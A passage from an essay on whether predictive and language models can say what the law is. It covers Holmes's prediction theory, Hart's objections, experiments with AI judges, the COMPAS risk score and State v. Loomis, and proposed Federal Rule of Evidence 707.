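| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The model predicted individual votes less accurately than the crowd but case outcomes more accurately. This is possible because a forecast can get several votes wrong and still get the outcome right. If the forecast is a 5–4 reversal and the Court reverses 9–0, the forecast is wrong on four votes but right on the outcome.

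Always guessing "reverse" is so accurate because the justices choose their own cases and mostly choose decisions they suspect are wrong. This is the base-rate problem again, and it means that a firm advertising 73% accuracy in predicting the Supreme Court might do no better than someone who always guesses "reverse".

The model's 82% is also less certain than it looks, as Stiglitz himself cautions, because the term had so few cases. His results cover 56, of which the model got 46 right. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

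*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 56, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the interval runs from 72% to 92%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 70% to 90%. Both intervals include the 73% accuracy of always guessing "reverse" and the crowd's 76%. The model's lead over the crowd is about three cases.

It is fairer to compare the methods case by case, because they predicted the same cases. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model predicted "affirm" only nine times and was right seven times. In the other 47 cases it predicted "reverse", the same as a rule of always guessing "reverse". The model therefore did better than that rule in seven cases and worse in two. If each of the nine had been a coin toss, the model would have been right in at least seven about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of skill.

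The votes are better evidence, because there were 501 of them and the model beat the simple rule by nine percentage points. They aren't 501 independent tests, though, since justices hearing the same case often vote together. The model's probabilities are informative too. Stiglitz measures them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a vote to reverse and the actual vote, counted as 1 for "reverse" and 0 for "affirm". Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.17, which he compares with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal. The model has a smaller advantage over a forecaster who gives every vote the base rate of 65%, which would score 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23.

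When Stiglitz trained the model without the oral arguments, its accuracy on cases fell from 82% to 71%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing "reverse". This may be the most important result for a client deciding whether to go to court, because the parties have usually been litigating for years by the time the Supreme Court hears oral argument.

The Supreme Court takes unusually difficult cases, so errors in predicting its decisions don't show that courts in general are hard to predict. Any competent lawyer can predict what a court will do about an ordinary unpaid invoice. A model could eventually do much better than this one, so the argument against Holmes shouldn't depend on today's error rates.

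### Hart's objections

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the best-known criticism of Holmes's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart distinguished two ways of looking at a rule. An observer who takes the external point of view notices that cars tend to stop when the light turns red, and learns to predict this as he predicts rain from clouds. Drivers mostly take the internal point of view, treating the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising people who don't. A theory that covers only predictions leaves out the internal point of view, which explains much of the behaviour the observer is trying to predict.

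Hart also asked why the theory should start with the bad man. Many people are willing to do what the law requires and only want to know what it is, and others want to make a will or set up a company. The law guides these people outside court, and most of them will never appear before a judge.

Even in simple cases, a legal duty also differs from a prediction of what a court will do. If having a duty to pay a debt meant that a court would probably make you pay, a debtor who had bribed the judge would no longer have the duty. Hart observed that people say, without contradiction, that someone had an obligation and was certain to escape the consequences.

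The prediction theory of law is hardest to apply to judges. Suppose a Supreme Court justice is unsure how to read a statute, and a model gives an 80% chance that she will vote to reverse. The forecast doesn't help her, because she wants to know how she *ought* to vote according to law. If the law is only a forecast of what the Court will do, it depends partly on her own undecided vote. A trial judge could forecast what the appeals court would do, and lawyers sometimes talk about trial judges in this way. But the highest court has no higher court to forecast, so its judges need some other idea of what the law is.

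If the law is whatever courts do, the highest court also cannot get the law wrong. Hart argued, by comparison with a game, that a final decision can be mistaken. A scorer's rulings may be final, so that a goal counts if he says it does, but players can still say that he misapplied the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

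Holmes had an answer for some examples. In 1896 the Supreme Court held in *Plessy v. Ferguson* that states could segregate people by race, and it didn't reject segregation in schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. He could say that segregation was the law in the meantime and that it was bad law, since his aim was to separate what the law is from whether it is good. That answer doesn't work for plain mistakes. If a statute gives tenants 30 days to appeal, and a court of last resort misreads this as 20 and rejects an appeal filed on day 25, the tenant has lost. Her lawyer would still be right to tell her that the court got the law wrong, but on Holmes's definition that statement makes no sense.

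### What an adviser needs

Defenders of Holmes often say that he was speaking to people who advise clients, not to judges, and the text supports this. He opens by saying that lawyers study in order to appear before judges or to keep people out of court. When he turns to judges, he says that they have failed to recognise their duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage", and he doesn't tell them to predict anything. That duty can't be a prediction that someone will punish them for neglecting it. Luban (1997) connects Holmes's theory with his ideas about legal practice in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, and argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate what he meant to establish.

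This is probably the most charitable reading, and it leaves him with the sensible claim that a client facing a lawsuit needs a good forecast more than a theory of justice. But that claim doesn't support the argument about models. An accurate predictor would be a useful adviser, but its accuracy wouldn't establish what the law is or how a judge should decide.

Even an adviser needs more than a forecast of what a court will do, as Holmes's own example of breaking a contract and paying the damages shows. According to Vanderbilt Law School, *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, at least when the user wasn't a lawyer, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Because the question already assumed that damages would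 make up the loss, the models could agree about what a court would do and still disagree about whether that was a good enough reason to break a promise.

An adviser also has to persuade the court. In *Thompson v. United States*, a case from the 2024 term, the Supreme Court ruled for a man convicted of making false statements to a federal agency, holding that the statute didn't cover statements that are misleading but not false. Stiglitz's model had predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction. He suspects that it relied on their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants, and that their commitment to the exact words of a statute outweighed that scepticism. A lawyer who had only the forecast, and didn't understand how the two justices read statutes, might have given up on them instead of arguing from the statute's wording.

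Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell made this kind of objection in 2018. They described using machine learning to predict rulings as a "jurisprudence of behaviourism", after the school of psychology that studied how stimuli produce responses and ignored what happened in between. They argued that prediction replaces persuasion in such research. Their main target was a 2016 study that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy from the words in the court's own published judgments. That wording may have reflected a decision the judges had already made.

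Holmes might have agreed with some of this. He said that even if a whimsical emperor had to approve every decision, anyone trying to predict his rulings would look for some rational explanation of them. Holmes assumed that lawyers would predict courts by understanding them, which was the only way to do it in 1897.

### Giving a model a case to decide

Researchers can also give a model the papers in a case and ask it to decide the case rather than predict the outcome. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have tried this twice, using cases that other researchers had already given to human judges.

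The first case came from an experiment in Spamann and Kloehn's *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016). In it, 32 American federal judges (31 by Posner and Saran's count) spent 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The case had four versions, in which the precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision and the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The judges responded much more to the defendant than to the precedent, though law professors had expected the precedent to matter more.

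In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same four versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and disregards everything else. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude wrote and they edited, they report trying to change this with different instructions. When they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. It still gave the formalist answer when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule.

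GPT-4o followed the precedent closely but predicted actual judges' decisions poorly. Under Holmes's theory, its answers were wrong about the law, because real courts would have decided differently. Most lawyers would say that its answers were at least arguably right and that the judges had let something irrelevant influence them.

The contrast is sharper in the second case, which Posner and Saran used to study GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. For *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide this case, which concerned a car accident. They varied where the court sat, where the accident happened and which party seemed sympathetic. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while those in South Dakota had to follow a looser standard and decide which state had the closest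 connection to the dispute. The choice of state law determined whether damages were capped. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. Their 2021 draft also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

Posner described the AI models' results in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

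An insurance company deciding how much to offer the victim of such an accident would want to know that many judges ignore the cap, and so would Holmes's bad man. But it would be strange to conclude that the cap wasn't the law, or that a model made a legal error by applying it.

Posner doesn't think these results show that AI models are better judges. He argues that experienced judges differ from law students and that nobody would want law students on the bench. On this view, a good judge knows when following the rules strictly would be unjust, and a formalist model lacks that judgement.

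The experiments give this view only limited support. In the war crimes case, the judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, a feature chosen because the law treats it as irrelevant, and an unsympathetic defendant could fairly complain about that. In the car accident case, which had nearly twice as many judges, sympathy had no detectable effect. A judge who ignores a cap on damages may be wisely departing from an unfair rule, or may be misunderstanding a complicated area of law. The results also don't show much about how well a model would judge. Both cases tested whether a judge follows fairly clear legal guidance, but courts most need judges for cases where good lawyers disagree over what the law is.

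### Two gaps

Some lawyers and judges want to use language models for those harder questions. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked several models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He described the answers as helpful, though the outcome didn't depend on them. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude whole case files and asked it to write the court's opinion.

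*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that such methods have to close two gaps before courts can use them. One is a reliability gap. If a researcher surveyed a single consumer with questions made up on the spot, nobody would trust the result, because a second survey would probably come out differently. Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined the published experiments and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change the answer, often in ways that would have changed who won.

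This seems to conflict with the perfect consistency that Posner reports, but his cases had fairly clear legal answers, which disputes over interpretation often lack. When the arguments are evenly balanced, a slight difference in wording can change a model's answer. Posner accepts that some cases are so close that they amount to a coin toss, and he wants a human to decide those so that people can argue about the decision.

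The second gap, which Grimmelmann and colleagues call epistemic, is between what a method measures and what its users think it measures. More consistency wouldn't close it. Asking a huge sample of breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the sun is would give a very stable answer, but it would measure the buyers' beliefs rather than the sun's temperature. Similarly, a model might give the same definition of "landscaping" a thousand times even if the people who signed the insurance policy would have understood the word differently.

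This gap affects the first premise of the argument for relying on a model that decides cases, which is that the model was accurate on past cases. A court's ruling shows whether a model forecast it correctly, but when the model itself makes the decision, it is unclear what to compare its output with. A hospital can telephone its patients a month later to learn who had a heart attack, but no later event reveals whether a court interpreted a contract correctly. Developers could compare the model with past judges, but then it would score best by copying them, including their bias and their mistakes about damages caps. It would resemble the hospital model whose developers score it against cardiologists' opinions.

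Comparing the model's predictions with the decisions of the court it advises is even less useful once the court defers to it. If judges adopt whatever the model predicts, its accuracy rises to 100%, however bad its predictions are. This is an extreme case of a prediction influencing its own outcome. If the law were simply what courts do, a court that always followed the model could never discover that the model was wrong about the law.

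Lawyers can still assess a model's legal work. They can recognise a bad argument, and they largely agree on the answers to questions like the damages cap. Panels of experts could grade a model's decisions without knowing who wrote them. But they would be grading legal reasoning, so they would have very little to grade if the model gave only verdicts.

### The right result for the right reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if the technology worked. A system that accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide each case would still base its predictions on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. It would reach the same result as the judge, but not for her reasons.

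A judge could, in principle, always rule correctly by looking only at sentence length in the briefs, if good cases happened to attract lawyers who write short sentences. If she later admitted this, every losing party would have a legitimate complaint, even though each of them deserved to lose, because they were entitled to have someone consider their arguments and she never did. Sentence length, like the white hat in Holmes's example, is legally irrelevant, so it should not decide a case even if it helps predict the result.

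How much this counts against actual models depends on what they do internally, which is hard to find out. A model might represent the content of legal arguments or only count words. It would be rash to assume that all of today's language models only count words, but it would also be rash for a court to infer from correct results that a model represents the arguments, since both kinds of model could produce those results.

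A court's reasons also matter after the case is over. Suppose a court rules against a landlord who is trying to evict a tenant. If the reason is that the notice came a day late, the next landlord can send it earlier, but that won't help if the reason is that the notice was emailed instead of sent on paper. The same verdict creates a different rule depending on the reason, so lower courts and other landlords need to know which reason the court had. A verdict alone commits the court to hardly anything, but Stiglitz cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument that giving a reason does commit a judge, who after rejecting one notice for being late has to reject the next late one or explain the difference.

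A language model can write out a rationale. In 2019, before the current models existed, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that if a computer can write opinions that experienced lawyers find as persuasive as those of human judges, there is no good reason to care how it produced them. People already evaluate human judges' opinions by what is on the page.

This has some force, because human opinions aren't a reliable record of how judges decide either. Posner calls the formal reasoning in published opinions the "official story" and says it often differs from what moved the judge. AI models learn from the official story. He also says it isn't clear that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision, and the experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions support this doubt. Babic and colleagues, who compared opaque models with trial judges whose rulings are reviewed on appeal,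 would say that whether the stated reasons are sound matters more than how they came about.

Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that a well-written opinion used to be evidence that someone had worked through the sources and arguments, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. Language models can produce one without that work. This doesn't matter for some products, such as computer code, which people value for what it does and can test by running it. But people accept a judge's opinion as legitimate mostly because it represents a principled path from the legal sources to a conclusion. So the persuasiveness that Volokh would use as a test is weaker evidence now than when he proposed it.

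They take no position on whether only humans could ever judge, and they are more optimistic about other uses of AI in legal practice. A judge who asks a model for a draft, reads the cases it cites and confirms that each step of the reasoning holds can honestly adopt the reasons as her own. She would not be relying on the model in the strict sense. But a fluent draft may make this checking seem unnecessary, and a judge with 300 other cases waiting has a strong incentive to believe that it is.

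### The long run and the single case

Someone could still argue for the predictor on grounds of accuracy. Suppose there is an agreed way to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and that judges decide 85% of some type of case correctly while a model decides 95% correctly. Over 10,000 cases, the model would spare 1,000 people a wrong decision, and insisting on human reasoning would seem hard to justify to them.

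Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, who study artificial intelligence and law, objected to this argument in 2021. They say a judge deciding a particular case should not aim for fewer errors in the long run. Her task is to do justice to the people in front of her, and she can't tell from a success rate across thousands of other disputes whether the claim before her is well founded. A forecast would help her more if it came with legal reasons she could weigh.

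The objection is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. The long run is made up of single cases, and each of those 1,000 people suffered an injustice in one of them. Before anyone knew the facts, a person who expected to end up in court might sensibly choose the model, just as a patient might choose the more accurate diagnosis.

The loser of a case may have been wrongly judged under either system, but a judge's reasons give him a way to challenge the decision. He can look for an error in them and show it to an appeals court, which can then correct it. If he has only the model's verdict and its 95% success rate, he has no grounds for appeal, and the appeals court can only run the same model again. Appeals can therefore correct some of the human judges' 15% of wrong decisions but not the model's 5%, so a fair comparison would count the errors that remain after appeals. The model might still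 have fewer, especially in small claims where few people appeal.

This suggests that the type of case matters a good deal. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system for settling disputes privately, and Posner thinks AI may be adopted more widely there before it is in the courts. Two companies that want a fast, cheap answer about a late delivery can agree in advance to accept an AI's verdict, but a person the state wants to imprison has made no such agreement.

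### Law that stops changing

The law develops through the cases that people bring, so a predictor can affect it even if it never decides a case. Stiglitz expects real benefits from good forecasts. People who know their legal position are more likely to obey the law, and parties who agree about their chances are more likely to settle and save the cost of a trial. But he worries about what happens if people rely on forecasts too much.

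Suppose most courts would uphold an old rule, but perhaps one in twenty would now abandon it. A lawsuit challenging the rule costs $20,000 and would win $200,000. With a 5% chance of success, the claim is worth $10,000 on average, which is less than the cost of suing, so a well-advised client does not sue. If 20 clients sued in different courts anyway, the chance that at least one court would abandon the rule would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If none sued, it would be zero. The forecast is perfectly calibrated and each client acts sensibly on it, but the rule survives because nobody challenges it. Later models will then learn from a record that contains no successful challenges.

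Stiglitz's historical example is *Brown v. Board of Education*. Thurgood Marshall, who argued for the families challenging school segregation, doubted that a majority of the Court would overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, so an expectation of defeat doesn't stop everyone. But few litigants have an organisation behind them and a cause important enough to risk losing for, and most legal change comes from less famous cases in which a court finds that an old rule doesn't quite fit new facts.

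Fewer trials would also mean fewer published opinions. Stiglitz cites research showing that state courts came to decide fewer disputes over online consumer contracts, which held back the law on the subject. Precedents go out of date if courts don't renew them. The decline in trials might partly correct itself, since models trained on outdated opinions would predict worse, and people would go back to court when they could no longer agree on their chances. Stiglitz doubts that the result would be a healthy balance.

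In March 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts said that it might take "a great deal of courage" for a judge to rule against an algorithm's confident prediction of who should win. A litigant like Marshall would then have to overcome the forecast twice, once when deciding whether to sue and again when persuading the judge.

Holmes would have disliked this outcome. He called it revolting to have no better reason for a rule than that it dates from the time of Henry IV, and worse still if the rule persists from "blind imitation of the past". He wanted judges to say what purpose a rule serves so that they could drop it when it no longer served one. A court that followed a model trained on old decisions would be imitating the past, and without stated reasons nobody could tell which rules no longer served a purpose.

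As a remedy, Stiglitz proposes that courts control the information that models learn from. Some appeals courts announce which judges will hear a case about two months ahead, while others wait until the morning of the hearing. Later announcements would make forecasts harder, and so would unsigned opinions or a ban on publishing dissents, which some European courts already have. Announcing the judges later would be easy and do little harm. Hiding dissents seems a serious loss, because the reasons for changing a rule often first appear in print in a dissent.

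## Opaque predictions as evidence and as grounds for official decisions

Most models that reach a courtroom inform the decision rather than make it. A party offers a model's output as evidence, or an official relies on it when setting a sentence or refusing a benefit. Courts were wary of numbers offered as proof long before machine learning, and their reasons apply much more strongly to some opaque models than to others.

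### The gatecrashers

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid to get in. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. They issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether he paid or climbed over the fence. The chance that he didn't pay is 0.501. A civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so it seems the organisers should win. They should then also win against each of the other 999 spectators and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people have already paid.

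Most people think the organisers should lose. This view is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, because a court that found against everyone would make 499 mistakes and a court that found for everyone would make 501. People are also reluctant to find against someone when the probability is much higher than 0.501. In 1979 the law professor Charles Nesson described a prison yard where 24 of 25 prisoners kill a guard while the other one hides. The chance that any given prisoner took part is 96%, but hardly anyone would convict him on that basis. Yet courts convict people on the word of eyewitnesses who may well be less reliable than that.

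Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence causally linked to the particular defendant. If a guard correctly testifies that she saw him climb the fence, his climbing caused her testimony. The attendance figures don't depend on anything that distinguishes him from the people who paid, so a verdict based on them could be correct only by luck.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, based on whether evidence is sensitive to the truth. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Had the man paid, the guard probably would not have testified against him, but the attendance figures would have been almost exactly the same. Enoch and his co-authors think sensitivity matters because of incentives. They doubt that courts should value it for its own sake, since that could mean accepting more wrong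 verdicts to have a better claim to knowledge.

Suppose admission costs $20 and a spectator who loses in court has to pay $100. If the court finds against everyone, each spectator loses $100 whether or not he paid for admission, so buying a ticket only costs him another $20. Now suppose the court relies on a camera that identifies 95% of gatecrashers and wrongly accuses 5% of everyone else. Gatecrashing then costs $95 on average and buying a ticket costs $25, so people have a reason to buy one.

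This is a good reason for a general rule against bare statistics, but it can't be the whole explanation. A verdict against a spectator who had paid would still seem unfair even if nobody in the crowd knew how courts decide such cases.

### DNA matches and risk scores

Anyone can follow the arithmetic behind the attendance figures, so their fault is something other than opacity, and an opaque output need not have it.

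Forensic laboratories use programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele to analyse samples that contain DNA from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's measurements if the suspect's DNA were in the mixture, divided by their probability if it weren't. Jurors can't follow the calculation, and the vendors restrict access to their code. But the output passes Thomson's test because, if the suspect left blood at the scene, his leaving it caused the match. It also passes the sensitivity test because, if he hadn't left any, the program would very probably not have reported a match.

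The COMPAS recidivism score does much worse. ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that 63% of the people who were arrested again within two years had received a medium or high score, but so had 32% of those who weren't. Such a score was therefore about twice as common among people who were arrested again.

| Evidence | Can people follow it? | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rodeo attendance figures | Yes | about 1 |
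| Medium or high COMPAS score | No, the formula is secret | about 2 |
| DNA match on a good sample | Only partly | often over 1 million |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help distinguish the guilty from the innocent. The COMPAS score helps a little in predicting rearrest. About 45% of all defendants in ProPublica's data were arrested again, compared with about 61% of those with a medium or high score.

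A high likelihood ratio isn't enough by itself. If a partial DNA profile matches one person in a million, and 10 million people could have left the sample, about 10 innocent people will match in addition to the person who left it. With no other evidence, the chance that a matching person left the sample is only about 1 in 11. This is the same base-rate problem as with the faulty components, and it is easy to overlook when police find a suspect by searching a database.

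The ratio's reliability also depends on how well the program has been tested. In 2016 the US president's council of science advisers concluded that studies had shown such programs to be valid for mixtures of up to three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The council wanted more evidence for more complicated mixtures. In a New York murder case that year, STRmix and TrueAllele gave conflicting results on whether a sample supported the presence of the defendant's DNA. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court let defence experts examine TrueAllele's code, under a confidentiality order, before the trial judge decided whether to admit its results.

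Risk scores have a deeper problem, because a crime that hasn't happened yet can't have caused the score. The score and the crime could share a cause, such as a drinking habit that led to past offences and will lead to more. But if 61 of every 100 people with a certain score are arrested again, the other 39 have the same score, so it can't show which group a defendant belongs to.

This objection doesn't justify banning only risk scores, because a parole board that predicts someone's behaviour from experience also relies on what similar people did, and may be less accurate than a score. If courts rejected all such evidence, they would have to stop considering whether anyone is dangerous. It is more sensible never to treat a risk score as proof of what somebody did, and to limit what officials may do to a person because of a prediction.

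The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", which is close to what Thomson asked for.

### *State v. Loomis*

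In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

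Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It pointed out that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS weighted them. It accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

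The Wisconsin court did set conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The score can help a judge decide whether a low-risk offender could safely stay out of prison, or what conditions to attach to probation. Any report containing the score must also carry warnings that:

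- the company keeps the formula secret, so nobody can say how it weighs the factors
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders too high
- nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing

These conditions are less strict than they look. A judge who has read "high risk" can't easily disregard it, and she can always find other reasons for the sentence she already has in mind. A 2017 note in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings tell judges to be careful but not how much to discount the score. The missing Wisconsin study also left premise 2 of the argument for reliance unsupported, since nobody had checked that the people being sentenced were like those on whom the developers had tested the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson,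 who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

### How accurate COMPAS is

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of untrained people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex and criminal record. The volunteers predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

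| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One volunteer, on average | 62.1% |
| Majority of 20 volunteers | 67.0% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Formula using only age and number of past convictions | 66.8% |

The last three figures are too close to rank, given a sample of 1,000 defendants. Always predicting "no arrest" would have been right about 55% of the time.

Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS used 137 facts about each defendant. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, replied that only six of these enter the risk score and that the rest help staff decide what support an offender needs. If Equivant is right, typing errors matter less. With an error rate of 1% per answer, about 6% of defendants would have a mistake that could affect their score, compared with 75% if all 137 answers counted. The secrecy would also be harder to justify, because a formula with six inputs should be easy to explain.

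Zhiyuan Lin and co-authors repeated the experiment in 2020. They got similar results under the same conditions, but the volunteers did worse than algorithms when they weren't told after each answer whether it was right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback either. The volunteers also did worse when the descriptions were longer and closer to what a judge would read. These findings are a fair defence of statistical prediction in general, but they give little reason to prefer COMPAS to the formula with two inputs, which is also a statistical method.

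The best-known dispute is about race. ProPublica reported that among defendants who were *not* arrested again, 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had received medium or high scores. The company answered that a given score meant about the same risk of arrest whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the share of harmless people whom a tool flags by mistake is

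*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

where *p* is the group's base rate of rearrest, *v* is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and *s* is the tool's sensitivity. Suppose *v* and *s* are both 60% for two groups. If half of one group is arrested again, the tool wrongly flags 40% of its harmless members. If 35% of the other group is arrested again, it wrongly flags about 22%. An imperfect tool can't equalise all of these rates while the base rates differ, so a court has to choose which kind of equality matters most. The records also count arrests, not crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, part of the difference in base rates comes from the policing.

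The case for relying on COMPAS is weak even if only accuracy matters. Its accuracy is modest, and Rudin's three rules match it, as does Dressel and Farid's model, which uses only two facts about the defendant. Defendants can't examine the COMPAS formula, yet its predictions are no more accurate than those of these simpler models.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply at trial but not at sentencing. Rule 702 allows an expert to testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that her testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI model to reach her conclusion, the judge examines the model as well. But a party may present a model's output without an expert. For example, a technician might run a face-recognition program and report the match without knowing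 how the program works. It is then unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The version the committee published in August 2025 would have required such "machine-generated evidence" to meet the standards of Rule 702 even without an expert witness.

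Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Of these, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee considered three new versions. One would have required an expert to convince the judge that the system is reliable, and another would have required an expert at the trial as well. The members preferred the third, which would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The judge could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances".

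The redraft also limits the rule to artificial intelligence and requires the party to warn its opponent in advance. It exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. The committee's reporter, who drafts the text, gave the example of distances from Google Maps. Courts already rely on the track record of Google Maps, since anyone can check a distance against a road sign, even though few judges could explain how Google computes it.

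Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how the developers trained the system, and by establishing, "for example through validation studies", that it has a low error rate. The expert doesn't have to explain the individual result.

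This resembles the hybrid view of justified belief that Schmidt and Blatt describe, in which reliability justifies a belief but somebody has to give reasons for thinking the source is reliable. The compromise is reasonable because an absolute ban on unexplained outputs would exclude some very good evidence, and a rule that ignored opacity would admit models like the COVID-19 networks that recognised letters on X-rays.

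The compromise depends on what counts as a "low rate of error", which the draft does not specify. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers in a validation study. That rate is excellent if the police compare a photograph with one suspect, but if they search a database of 1 million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether the training data represent the relevant population, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. A judge who took these points seriously would ask for the error rate in database searches, but she would need a lawyer or expert who knew to raise the issue.

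Critics disagreed about whether the rule was too strict or too lax. The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, argued that the published version could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely. Others told the committee that the need to pay for technical experts would favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation argued instead, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the wording would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A related charge was that the rule would help parties offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who had advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

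She seems to be right about that. The Justice Department would still rather have no rule, because it thinks that trial judges can already demand an expert and that the problem hasn't appeared in practice. But Furman records that Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues already encounter such evidence. She said that a plain software copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that if police run the copy through an AI tool to infer who the important contacts are, the tool is doing an expert's work.

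A witness at a hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) wanted standards written for machines rather than borrowed from the rule for human experts. The difficulty is that the same output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

Once the judge has admitted the output, the jury may see it without hearing from a witness the other side can question. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether the opponent can meaningfully test such evidence. The committee acknowledges this concern in its draft note. It suggests telling jurors not to assume that an output is reliable just because a machine produced it, and letting the opponent show that the system has produced inconsistent outputs. The rejected version would have gone further by requiring an expert at trial,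 but that would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702.

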